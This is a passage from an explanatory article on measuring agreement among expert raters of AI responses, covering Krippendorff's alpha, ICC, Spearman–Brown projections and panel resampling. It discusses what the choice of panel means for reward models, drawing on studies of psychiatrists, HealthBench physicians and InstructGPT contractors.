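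### Krippendorff's alpha

The ICC needs numerical scores and works most simply when every rater has scored every item. Krippendorff's alpha also handles categories and gaps in the data, and the raters can change from item to item. It compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement that would result from shuffling all the ratings among the items:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical ratings, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the dataset. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

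Raters A and B always differ by 2 points, so $D_o$ is $2^2 = 4$. The squared difference between any two of their six ratings averages 2.93, which makes alpha $1 - 4/2.93 \approx -0.36$. These raters have exactly the same preferences and one is just stricter, so a negative alpha does not necessarily mean that one rater likes what the other dislikes.

Alpha can also fall below zero when the items barely differ. Suppose two raters each score 20 responses, giving a 2 to one response and a 1 to the rest, but they choose different responses for the 2. They agree on 90% of the items, yet alpha is −0.03, because shuffling the ratings would produce about as much agreement. Something similar happened in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), where four raters judged how far AI models recognised a user's worsening delusions. Four of the models never left the lowest stage, and alpha for them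 was slightly negative even though the raters agreed more about them than about any others.

Anyone who sees a low alpha should therefore look at the ratings before concluding that the experts disagree. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported neither alpha nor any other agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Caban suggests a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is released.

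### What more raters would buy

If the raters come from one pool, a single-rater ICC is enough to predict the reliability of a larger panel's average. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the prediction:

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k\,\text{ICC}_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\text{ICC}_1}$$

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, report an ICC of 0.269 for a single psychiatrist rating AI replies. For the average of three, the formula gives

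$$\frac{3 \times 0.269}{1 + 2 \times 0.269} = \frac{0.807}{1.538} \approx 0.525$$

Nearly half the variance in the averages would still come from which three psychiatrists were on the panel and from their errors. To reach 0.75, a common standard for excellent reliability, the panel would need nine psychiatrists. For how well the replies set boundaries, the single-rater ICC was only 0.087, and the panel would need 32 psychiatrists to reach the same standard. At ten minutes per judgment, rating a thousand items would take a total of 1,500 hours with nine psychiatrists and over 5,300 with 32.

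The formula assumes that the extra raters are like the existing ones, so it measures stability within a pool and can't show whether the pool is the right one. Thirty-two psychiatrists from one hospital might have an excellent ICC because they share a supervisor's opinions, even if the rest of the profession disagrees. Caban similarly argues that when raters all judge material distorted in the same way, their agreement is agreement on the distortion.

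### How often a panel contradicts its own pool

Reliability coefficients are hard to picture, so it helps to calculate how often a small panel would reach the opposite verdict from the pool it came from. Suppose 60% of a large pool of experts prefer one response and 40% prefer the other. A developer draws three experts at random and records the majority's choice. That choice contradicts the pool if at least two of the three come from the 40%, which has a probability of

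$$3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3 = 0.352$$

Adding two more experts barely helps:

| Pool's split | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 9 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |
| 70–30 | 30% | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| 80–20 | 20% | 10% | 6% | 2% |

On a question that splits experts 60–40, the panel would need about 65 members to reduce the risk of its majority choosing the minority view to 5%. When four in five experts agree, the majority of a three-person panel matches the majority of experts about 90% of the time. Small panels are therefore a problem mainly on contested items.

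How much harm these reversals do depends on whether the same people are always in the minority. Suppose a thousand pairs of responses each split the pool 60–40. If different experts make up the 40% each time, almost every trio will contradict the pool on about 350 pairs, but the other 650 labels will match the pool's preference, so a reward model may still be able to learn what the pool generally prefers. If the minority is always the same 40%, for example because they hold a stricter standard, 65% of trios will agree with the pool on every pair and 35% will contradict it on every pair. The chance of a wrong label is 35% in both cases, but with a fixed minority, a developer who happens to choose one of the contradicting trios gets a reward model that has learned the minority's standard instead of the pool's.

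### Dropping raters and redrawing them

A developer with a real panel doesn't know how the wider pool of raters would split, but can vary the panel's membership and see how much the results change. Researchers call this method panel resampling. The simplest form leaves out one rater at a time, and a more thorough one repeats the analysis with every possible subset of the panel.

Zhao and colleagues did both with their painting specialists. They ranked the 50 paintings in each category by the judgments of one, three or four specialists, and compared each ranking with that of all five. They also split the five into two groups and compared the groups' rankings. The last column below shows roughly what the correlation would be if the specialists' opinions had nothing in common:

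| Rankings compared | From comparisons | From ratings | If opinions were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist and all five | 0.860 | 0.791 | 0.45 |
| Three specialists and all five | 0.947 | 0.910 | 0.77 |
| Four specialists and all five | 0.975 | 0.953 | 0.89 |
| Two separate groups | 0.836 | 0.757 | 0 |

The correlations of 0.975 and 0.953 from leaving one specialist out are inflated because they compare four people's average with an average that includes the same four. Even if five people rated at random, the correlation would be about $\sqrt{4/5} \approx 0.89$. Comparing separate groups is a fairer test because no specialist is in both, and the specialists still agreed well when split this way.

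A high correlation can also hide changes at the top of the ranking. When Zhao and colleagues left out one specialist, an average of 1.4 of the top ten paintings changed with comparisons and about 3 changed with ratings. This matters for best-of-N selection, which returns only the top-ranked output. The comparisons took about 108 hours in total, and the ratings took 7. The study trained no model on the specialists' judgments, so these results apply to the panel's own rankings and not to those of a reward model.

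Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, turn the subset method into a general measure of stability. They rank a set of AI systems with the full group of raters $R$, rank them again with a random subset $R'$, and average the agreement between the two rankings over many subsets:

$$\text{Stability} = \mathbb{E}_{R'}\big[\tau_b\big(\text{rank}(S_R),\ \text{rank}(S_{R'})\big)\big]$$

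When there are no ties, Kendall's $\tau_b$ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Six systems form 15 pairs, so if two rankings differ only by a swap of neighbours, $\tau_b$ is $14/15 - 1/15 \approx 0.87$. A stability of 1 means that no subset changes the ranking.

For real data, Bonagiri and colleagues instead report the standard deviation of each system's rank. On about 6,700 judgments of six chatbots by 65 raters, it averaged 0.259 places when the raters' majority decided each label. It fell to 0.197 with their own method, which estimates how reliable each rater is and gives partial credit when the right label is uncertain. On a set of medical summaries with only two expert raters, the standard deviation was 0.503 with majority labels and 0.587 with their method. That dataset had just 78 ratings, so the small panel may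 not be the only reason for the instability.

A ranking can also be stable for bad reasons. An alphabetical list, for example, stays the same whoever the raters are. Bonagiri and colleagues' method assumes that every response has a correct label and that raters who depart from it are making errors, so it may make a ranking more stable just by giving a dissenting rater less weight.

### Redrawing raters and items together

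A panel's results also depend on which items it happened to judge. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounts for chance in the selection of both items and raters. Its main algorithm draws items at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, draws raters in the same way, and builds a new dataset from those raters' judgments of those items. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the result varies.

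The algorithm resamples whole raters, so when a sample leaves out a strict rater, it leaves out all of that rater's judgments. A common shortcut resamples ratings separately for each item. The strict rater then appears on some items and not others, so the strictness averages out and the results look more certain than they are.

Pandita and colleagues measured the difference on 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. They simulated two AI models, one slightly worse than the other, and tested whether 5,000 ratings were enough to tell them apart. With accuracy as the measure, the shortcut gave a p-value of 0.019 and redrawing whole people gave 0.045, so the shortcut made the evidence look stronger. In the social media comments that Gordon and colleagues used for jury learning, each group of raters had worked through a batch of 20 comments. Keeping those batches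 together raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500. Both datasets come from large pools of non-experts, and the experiments concern evaluating models, not training them.

Redrawing people is crude when there are only three experts. Only ten different panels are possible, including those with repeated experts, and about one draw in nine consists of the same expert three times. The method also underestimates the variance of the panel's average by about a third. It is still better than the common practice of redrawing only the items. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses*, a study of answers to dental patients, redrew only the items with three evaluators. So did *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026). For one of its rating scales, it reports an alpha of 0.645, with an interval from 0.577 to 0.705. The paper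 acknowledges that such intervals hold only for the three annotators it used. Three others might have produced an alpha well outside the interval.

### Separate panels

The most convincing way to resample is to recruit a second panel that shares no members with the first. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) had two panels of three people choose the better of two customer-service conversations conducted by AI agents. One panel had an alpha of 0.451 and was unanimous on 59% of pairs, while the other had an alpha of 0.240 and was unanimous on 44%.

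One panel had a middling agreement score and the other a poor one, so if only one had taken part, the published score would have depended on which panel it was. But each panel judged its own 75 pairs, so one may have had easier material, and the gap between the alphas is small enough that chance could explain it. The six panelists were engineers and computer scientists at the same company, all with experience of AI agents. If both panels had judged the same pairs, the researchers could have compared their verdicts as well as their levels of agreement.

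In a 2021 experiment, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 10% of the submitted papers to two committees of reviewers who had been divided at random. Neither committee knew about the other. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers. The committees reached opposite decisions on 23.0% of them, whereas accepting papers at random at the same rate would have produced opposite decisions on 35.1%. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%.

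The 23.0% is if anything an underestimate, because it counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without these, the disagreement rate is 26.6%. Many papers were close calls, however, and the rate falls to 16.0% if a decision that the committee marked as borderline counts as compatible with the neighbouring one. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two still disagreed, so an agreement score computed within either committee would not have revealed the conflict.

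Before any discussion, the committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.575. With three reviewers per committee, the Spearman–Brown formula implies a reliability of about 0.31 for a single reviewer, not far from the psychiatrists' 0.269. After the reviewers read the replies to their reviews and discussed the papers, the correlation between committees rose only to 0.586. This is some evidence that the choice of panel still matters after discussion, though LMCA's raters gave each critique far more attention than a conference reviewer can give each argument in a paper.

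The committees agreed least about which papers were the best. If the conference had accepted only papers recommended for a talk or other special mention, about 3% of submissions, the other committee would have rejected 88.8% of one committee's choices. With random selection, that figure would have been only slightly higher, at about 97%. A reward model that picks the best of many good responses is similarly selective, so changing the panel may affect its choices more than a comparison of average scores would suggest.

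### Retraining a reward model for each panel

None of these methods shows what a reward model would learn. A model trained on many items might smooth over the panel's inconsistencies, or it might pick up a shared lean that is faint in any single rating and apply it everywhere. To find out, a developer has to train on several panels:

1. Recruit several panels with no members in common and have each judge the same items, with the same instructions and no contact between panels.
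2. Train a reward model on each panel's judgments, using the same starting model and settings. Repeat every training run with several random seeds, which fix such things as the order of the training examples.
3. Score a fresh set of responses with all the models, and compare the score gaps between responses to the same prompt.
4. Subtract the variation that comes from the seeds.
5. Have each model pick its favourite from the same candidate responses, and compare the picks.

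The seeds matter because two training runs on identical data produce somewhat different models. Let $\bar d_p$ be the average score gap between two responses across the $S$ models trained on panel $p$, and let $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ be the variance between models trained on the same panel. The variance due to the panels is then approximately

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{panel}} = \text{Var}_p(\bar d_p) - \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S}$$

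Suppose the averages have a variance of 0.10 between panels, the seed variance is 0.16, and each panel has four seeds. The panel variance is $0.10 - 0.04 = 0.06$. A developer who trained only one model per panel would see a variance of about 0.22 and might attribute all of it to the panels, although nearly three-quarters came from the seeds. With only a few panels, the estimate for any single pair of responses is very rough and can even be negative, so the developer should average the estimates over many pairs.

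Comparisons of the models' favourite responses also need correcting for differences between seeds. Suppose models trained on different panels choose different favourites for 40% of prompts, while models trained on the same panel with different seeds differ on 25%. Changing the panel then adds only 15 points. The developer should also score one model's favourite with another panel's model to see how much each difference matters, because the choice between two responses hardly matters if they are almost tied.

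The variation left after subtracting the variation due to random seeds still includes the raters' errors. A panel that judged the same items again a month later would give some different answers, and a reward model trained on those answers would differ too. Training on a second round of judgments from each panel would show how much of the variation comes from such errors and how much from having different people. The developer could also train a policy with each reward model and compare the policies' outputs, since training can magnify small differences in reward.

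The test could be affordable. LMCA got good results from 262 rated critiques. If six experts each rated 262 items at ten minutes apiece, the work would take 262 hours in total. There are ten ways to split the six into two trios. Trios from different splits would overlap, and the results would be weak evidence about experts outside the six, but they would show whether it matters which three of the six are chosen.

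None of the studies discussed so far runs this whole test with small expert panels, and there may be no published example. Gu and colleagues came closest by training separate reward models for two PhD researchers, but a single pair of individuals can't show how much panels typically vary. Anthropic's researchers divided their preference comparisons between two reward models but didn't divide the raters. The InstructGPT researchers tested reward models on raters left out of training, but those raters were contractors, not a small panel of experts.

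## Whether expert disagreement is error or a difference in standards

Reliability figures show how much experts disagree, but not why. Two psychiatrists may score a reply differently because one of them misread it, or because they want different things from a chatbot. Training or a second look can prevent many misreadings, and averaging over more raters reduces their effect, but averaging can't settle a disagreement about what a chatbot should do.

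If experts disagree mostly because they make mistakes, careful and competent panels will reach nearly the same scores, and a developer can use whichever panel is available. Modeling each rater separately would then mostly preserve their mistakes. If experts disagree mostly because they have different standards, whoever picks the panel also picks the values the reward model learns. That choice needs a justification, such as the consent of a wider group, or at least a method that keeps the standards separate and visible.

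### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues tested whether experts agree well enough to train AI systems on their judgments. They wrote prompts from imaginary users with symptoms of conditions such as depression, psychosis and ADHD, and varied how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. Four chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each answered 90 prompts.

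Three certified psychiatrists rated all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors: severity of potential harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, boundaries and actionability. Boundaries meant how clearly a reply conveyed the limits of an AI's role and advised professional help when the user needed it. Before starting, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings together. They then rated the replies independently, without knowing which chatbot had written each one.

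The experts agreed poorly on every factor. The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and the researchers count anything below 0.40 as poor. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203.

The psychiatrists' low agreement may be partly because the chatbots mostly wrote decent replies. Their average scores were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64, so there was limited real variation in quality for them to agree about. Their scores were not so far apart in absolute terms, as a typical score was about half a point from the average of all three. For comparison, the average distance is 0.44 for scores of 4, 4 and 5, and 0.67 for scores of 3, 4 and 5.

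The psychiatrists disagreed more when the stakes were higher. The average distance was 0.598 for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues say that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, but their results show slightly more for hallucinations (0.602). Each category had only 36 replies, so the gap between suicide and ADHD could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.26 points.

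### A score that no expert gave

The effect of averaging is clearest in the ratings of boundaries. The study's Rater C, a psychiatrist, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies. Rater A gave 170 replies a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2, so their two ratings for each of those 163 replies average to 3, a score neither of them gave.

When one psychiatrist gives a reply a 4 on boundaries and another gives it a 2, the average is 3. Under the rubric, a 4 means the reply states its role clearly and recommends professional care when warranted. A 2 means it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and a 3 means it has a partial disclaimer and is slightly too directive. The average therefore describes the reply in a way that neither psychiatrist did. Including Rater B's scores doesn't fix this, because the three psychiatrists averaged 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13 on boundaries across all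 the replies, and the mean of 3.16 doesn't reflect any one psychiatrist's standard.

In interviews, Rater C reported giving high marks only if a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, because a chatbot can't know how isolated a user is or whom else they might consult. Rater A said it was enough for the reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Both positions are reasonable, and the raters would still disagree if they read the replies more carefully.

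Averaging might not even produce a compromise in the trained model. Suppose Raters A and B don't care whether a reply includes the reminder. The averaged score then gives the reminder a third of the credit that Rater C does, but nothing counts against it, so Rater C's preference alone might lead a policy trained on that score to add the reminder every time.

The negative alpha that Jafari and colleagues report seems to reflect a steady gap between raters, which is enough to push alpha below zero. They interpret it as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But Rater C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies and to 96% of those that Rater A gave a 4, so Rater C's score hardly depended on Rater A's. The two disagreed about how strictly to score, but there is little sign that they ranked the replies in opposite orders. Much of this disagreement would disappear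 in pairwise comparisons, because Rater C gave both replies the same score in about 85% of all possible pairs.

### Whether three outlooks explain the scores

Each psychiatrist gave a 45- to 60-minute interview after finishing the ratings, and Jafari and colleagues found that each had a different clinical outlook. Rater A put safety first, asked "could this hurt someone?" of every reply, and generally gave good ratings to replies that passed that test. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make someone close the chat. Rater C stressed cultural context, since a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another.

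Jafari and colleagues conclude from this that the disagreement is principled and that further calibration wouldn't remove it. They add that long discussion might make the psychiatrists agree only by making them conform. If the disagreement is principled, a developer should ask experts to declare their outlook before rating and keep the ratings from each outlook separate.

The explanation is convincing for boundaries, where Rater C's stated rule fits the scores closely, but it is weaker elsewhere. Jafari and colleagues describe Rater C as seeing the most potential harm, because Rater C's averages on the two harm factors were the highest, at 4.73 and 4.78. But in the rubric they print, a 5 on those factors means no foreseeable harm. If Rater C followed the rubric, those averages mean Rater C saw the least harm. If Rater C read the scale backwards, some of the disagreement is a mistake. The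 explanation is also weaker because an interviewer would probably find three different outlooks after asking any three people why their scores differed.

The interviews also suggest that some disagreements may have arisen because raters imagined different patients, not because they were careless or had different values. The psychiatrists knew almost nothing about the users, so they had to imagine them, and Rater B pointed out that the same reply could be perfect for one patient and harmful for another. Two psychiatrists who would treat every real patient identically could therefore still disagree, and a paragraph about the patient might be enough to resolve the disagreement.

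Since no rater judged the same reply twice, the study can't show how much of the disagreement was error. It also had only three raters, all trained in the United States, who judged single replies instead of whole conversations. The researchers did not train a reward model on the ratings. They call their result an existence proof and say that other panels need to replicate it.

Some other panels have agreed about as poorly. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), eight to ten experts rated each simulated counselling session conducted by AI. The single-rater ICC was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four scales and 0.03 on a fifth, though the simulated clients were so compliant that the experts had little chance to see the skill the fifth scale measured. Agreement has also been low outside mental health and on text written by people. *Blinded Multi-Rater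 Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) had six senior diabetes clinicians rate answers to questions about glucose monitoring. For overall quality, the ICC was 0.154 for a chatbot's answers and 0.045 for clinicians' answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Experts who disagree with themselves

An expert with a firm standard should give the same item the same score twice. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts in language technology and IT who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. About three months later, the researchers asked experts to rescore some of the proposals. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while another 37.5% rose and 25% fell, each by one point.

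This is a striking amount of change, but it may rest on very little data. Lin and colleagues don't say how many scores they collected the second time, and their percentages are consistent with as few as eight. No score changed by more than a point. A changed score is also not always an error, since the experts may have learned something in the three months.

The same study gives a reason to be careful with experts' accounts of their own standards. The researchers adjusted a small language model to imitate each expert's scoring, first with only a description of the expert's background and then with the expert's stated criteria as well. Adding the criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine experts. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words, or that the criteria were rationalisations written after scoring. The model may instead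 have been bad at using the extra text, since it rarely matched even half of an expert's scores. Still, Jafari and colleagues also interviewed their psychiatrists after they had finished rating, so the same doubt applies to the three outlooks.

Ordinary raters can be much less steady. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two large datasets for people who had rated nearly the same thing more than once. PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings, contains 683 such pairs of ratings. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, and it's hard to see what standard could explain that.

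In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to an AI would be. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of requests that meant the same thing in different words, and found that 17% of the pairs differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown, perhaps because the second sounded like engineering. But the comparison used only three pairs of requests, and neither dataset comes from an expert panel.

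Consistency tests like these can miss differences in how raters interpret a criterion, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass, even if everyone else takes it to mean "comforting". Rater C, who gave nearly every reply a 2 on boundaries, would probably have passed easily. A rater's consistency therefore doesn't show that they are applying the standard the developer intended.

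### Errors that don't cancel

Some rating errors go mostly in one direction, so averaging doesn't remove them. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters gave harm ratings that were about 13 points lower on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed them, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. Part of the gap in ratings may come from the scale, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But a developer who assumed that the less consistent raters' errors would average out could still have ended up with a more permissive model.

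Raters who share working conditions may also err in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that strain on the job shifts raters' preferences. In their example, 20% of judgments come from raters under strain, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of reply. The pooled preference for that kind of reply would then rise by $0.20 \times 15 = 3$ points. If preferences would otherwise split evenly, the Bradley–Terry gap would move from 0 to about 0.12.

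They make five testable predictions. One is that the more distressing material raters have seen, the more they will prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional validation. Testing this would require companies' internal records of who rated what and when. The hypothesis would be weaker if preferences stayed stable over time after researchers accounted for changes in topic, instructions and model version. So far, the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, and nobody has shown that strain affects preference ratings. This would be simple to check on an expert panel, where a psychiatrist might read dozens of messages about suicide in a row.

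### Physicians and HealthBench

Far more data on expert disagreement comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well AI models answer health questions. Physicians judged whether replies met particular criteria, such as seeking missing context or referring an emergency. HealthBench reported 55% to 75% agreement between physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

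The physicians' agreement is weaker than it sounds. They said a criterion was met 77% of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would disagree on $2 \times 0.77 \times 0.23 \approx 35\%$ of cases. Corrected for chance, the physicians' agreement is a little under 0.4.

Borgohain and Mariathas then found that differences in the physicians' overall leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their judgments, and differences between the criteria for 15.8%. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Hardly any of the physicians were consistently strict or lenient, unlike on the psychiatrists' panel.

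The choice of physicians still matters. A physician can be strict about emergencies and relaxed about everything else, which a measure of general leniency doesn't capture. When the researchers let each physician have a personal standard for each criterion, these standards accounted for roughly 8% of the total, about half of the share previously attributed to the criteria. The remaining 81.8% is hard to interpret. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute it to noise in the physicians' judgments, but it also includes real differences between replies, such as when one plainly met a criterion and another plainly didn't.

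The study's most useful finding is that physicians disagreed more often when a prompt was ambiguous or left out relevant context. They split on 28.0% of these cases, compared with 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. A separate group process had sorted the prompts by type of uncertainty. The finding fits Rater B's remark about imagining different patients, and it suggests that better prompts would remove some disagreement without anyone changing their standards. The effect is limited, though, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

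No physician judged the same case twice, so HealthBench can't separate slips from differences in standards either. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research on breast biopsies that shows how common slips could be. On borderline samples, pathologists agreed with a reference diagnosis 48% of the time. When they re-examined such samples later, they agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

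### Task, rubric, background or time

The philosophers and AI researchers who rated LMCA's arguments resolved most of their large disagreements after seven to eight hours of discussion, but they may differ less from the psychiatrists than this suggests. The psychiatrists' typical distance of half a point on a 1-to-5 scale is 13% of the range. Before discussion, LMCA's experts were 8% to 13% of the range away from their eventual average. The two measures aren't identical, but they suggest that the psychiatrists' independent ratings weren't much further apart. The psychiatrists' ICC is also lower because the chatbots' replies were mostly decent, whereas LMCA's critiques ranged from hopeless to excellent.

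The psychiatrists also had no chance to reconcile their scores. They discussed practice items for 90 minutes before the ratings began, and they never revisited a score. LMCA's raters spent about nine minutes of meeting time on each critique. At that pace, the psychiatrists would have needed about 50 hours to discuss all 360 replies.

Time can't be the whole explanation, because some panels agree well without long discussion of each item. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts rated diagnoses and treatment plans. The ICC for their averaged scores ranged from 0.748 for instructions on taking a medicine to 0.940 for Western diagnoses, which corresponds to about 0.37 to 0.76 for a single expert. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), three clinical experts checked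 AI responses against lists of specific points written for each patient, and any two of them agreed on 84% of the points on average. (That figure doesn't correct for chance.)

What raters have to judge evidently matters even when the people stay the same. The four raters in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* agreed well on how far a model had recognised a user's delusions, but poorly on how much emotional support it gave:

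| Raters | What they judged | Single-rater ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Three psychiatrists | Eight qualities of mental health replies | 0.09–0.30 |
| Counselling experts | Five qualities of simulated sessions | 0.03–0.26 |
| Six diabetes clinicians | Overall quality of a chatbot's answers | 0.15 |
| Five experts in Chinese medicine | Diagnoses and treatment plans | 0.37–0.76 |
| Four raters of AI responses to delusions | Recognition of the delusion | 0.82 |
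| The same four raters | Emotional support | 0.37 |

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) offers the best comparison with the psychiatrists because it covers the topic on which they disagreed so much. Six licensed clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users at various levels of suicide risk, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Their overall alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.147 for the psychiatrists.

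Several things could explain the gap. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians trained together, then rated whole conversations of up to 20 turns on a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked a direct question about suicidal thoughts. The researchers checked their agreement and gave them feedback after every 30 conversations. Alpha was 0.81 after the first 30 and 0.77 at the end, so the clinicians didn't drift apart, although this wouldn't reveal a drift they all shared. All six also had a common background, since they worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the rubric. LMCA's raters likewise had a detailed rubric and close professional ties. Jafari and colleagues, by contrast, chose their psychiatrists because they differed from one another.

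A detailed rubric can also produce agreement by taking a decision away from the raters. The one that Bentley and colleagues used says that failing to tell the user they are talking to an AI is "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause harm. Rater C would have had to accept that. The clinicians' agreement shows that they could apply this rule, and not that they would all have chosen it. If the psychiatrists had used the same rubric, their scores might have matched while their opinions stayed as far apart as before. The values would have come from whoever wrote the rubric, so membership of that group would matter more than membership of the panel. (Its authors did consult outside clinicians and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts.)

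The clinicians sometimes disagreed sharply even with a detailed rubric. When two of them disagreed, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would start with repeat judgments. Suppose 24 psychiatrists write down what they want from a mental health chatbot, including whether it must say that it is an AI. They then choose the better of two replies to each of 50 prompts, and judge the same pairs again several weeks later, without discussing them in between. At ten minutes per judgment, this takes 400 hours in total.

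Let $s$ be how often a psychiatrist makes the same choice both times, and $a$ how often two different psychiatrists make the same choice. If everyone slips equally often and independently, the share of pairs on which two psychiatrists really have different preferences is

$$d = \frac{s - a}{2s - 1}$$

If psychiatrists agree with themselves 85% of the time and with one another 64% of the time, $d$ is $0.21/0.70 = 30\%$. The weeks between the rounds matter because psychiatrists who remembered their first choices would seem more consistent than they are. If the real differences also match what the psychiatrists wrote down in advance, that would be much stronger evidence of different outlooks than interviews held afterwards.

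The researchers could then vary one thing at a time. Giving half of the psychiatrists a description of each user would show how much disagreement comes from imagining different patients. Giving half of them a detailed rubric would show what the rubric contributes, provided the researchers also asked each psychiatrist which reply they would want their own patient to receive. If the rubric scores agreed but those answers didn't, the psychiatrists would have followed the rubric while still holding different standards.

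To test whether discussion helps, some psychiatrists would talk through their choices in groups of three while others reviewed theirs alone for the same length of time. Equal improvement would suggest that the psychiatrists had mainly been correcting slips. If discussion helped more, they should judge new replies alone a month later, since agreement that came only from social pressure would probably fade. Only some of the groups should share an outlook, to show how much a common background helps.

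Jafari and colleagues could have estimated how much of their psychiatrists' disagreement was error by asking each psychiatrist to rate 50 of the 360 replies a second time.

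## How much the choice of raters changes the trained model

Raters can disagree a lot without the trained model changing much, because some of their disagreement cancels out over thousands of judgments. Several teams have measured how changing the raters affects the model, nearly always with crowd workers rather than small expert panels.

### InstructGPT's held-out raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare responses for InstructGPT. OpenAI chose them partly for how well they handled sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with its researchers on a practice task. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

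The researchers divided the contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups and tested it on the fifth. They did this five times, leaving out a different group each time. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of contractors they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of contractors they hadn't. Guessing would get 50%, so the models' advantage over guessing was about seven-eighths as large with new raters. For comparison, contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

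The small gap suggests that the choice of raters matters little within that group of 40, but it provides little evidence about anyone else. The held-out contractors had passed the same screening as the rest, read the same instructions and asked the researchers questions in the same chat room. Each test also left out only about eight people, so the model was still trained on ratings from about 32 of their colleagues.

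Suppose the applicants were of two kinds who disagree on 30% of comparisons, and the screening kept only the kind that agreed with the researchers. A reward model that predicts 75% of these contractors' choices would do equally well on the held-out contractors. For the rejected applicants, it would be right 75% of the time where the two kinds agree and 25% of the time where they don't, or 60% overall. The held-out test would not detect this 15-point gap because it included none of the rejected applicants.

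OpenAI also hired contractors who had not taken the screening test and whose judgments it didn't use for training. They ranked the finished models much as the training contractors did, and strongly preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3. This is better evidence about outsiders, although the new contractors came from the same vendors. But the comparison was easy, because OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. The largest InstructGPT model beat it in 85% of direct comparisons. People with quite different standards could agree that a model that follows instructions is better than one that often doesn't.

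InstructGPT's developers wrote that the model had learned their own preferences as well as their contractors', because they wrote the contractors' instructions and settled the difficult cases. They didn't claim that the contractors represented humanity. To save money, they had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so it is rarely possible to tell from the data which ones contractors would have disagreed about.

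### Models trained on different groups

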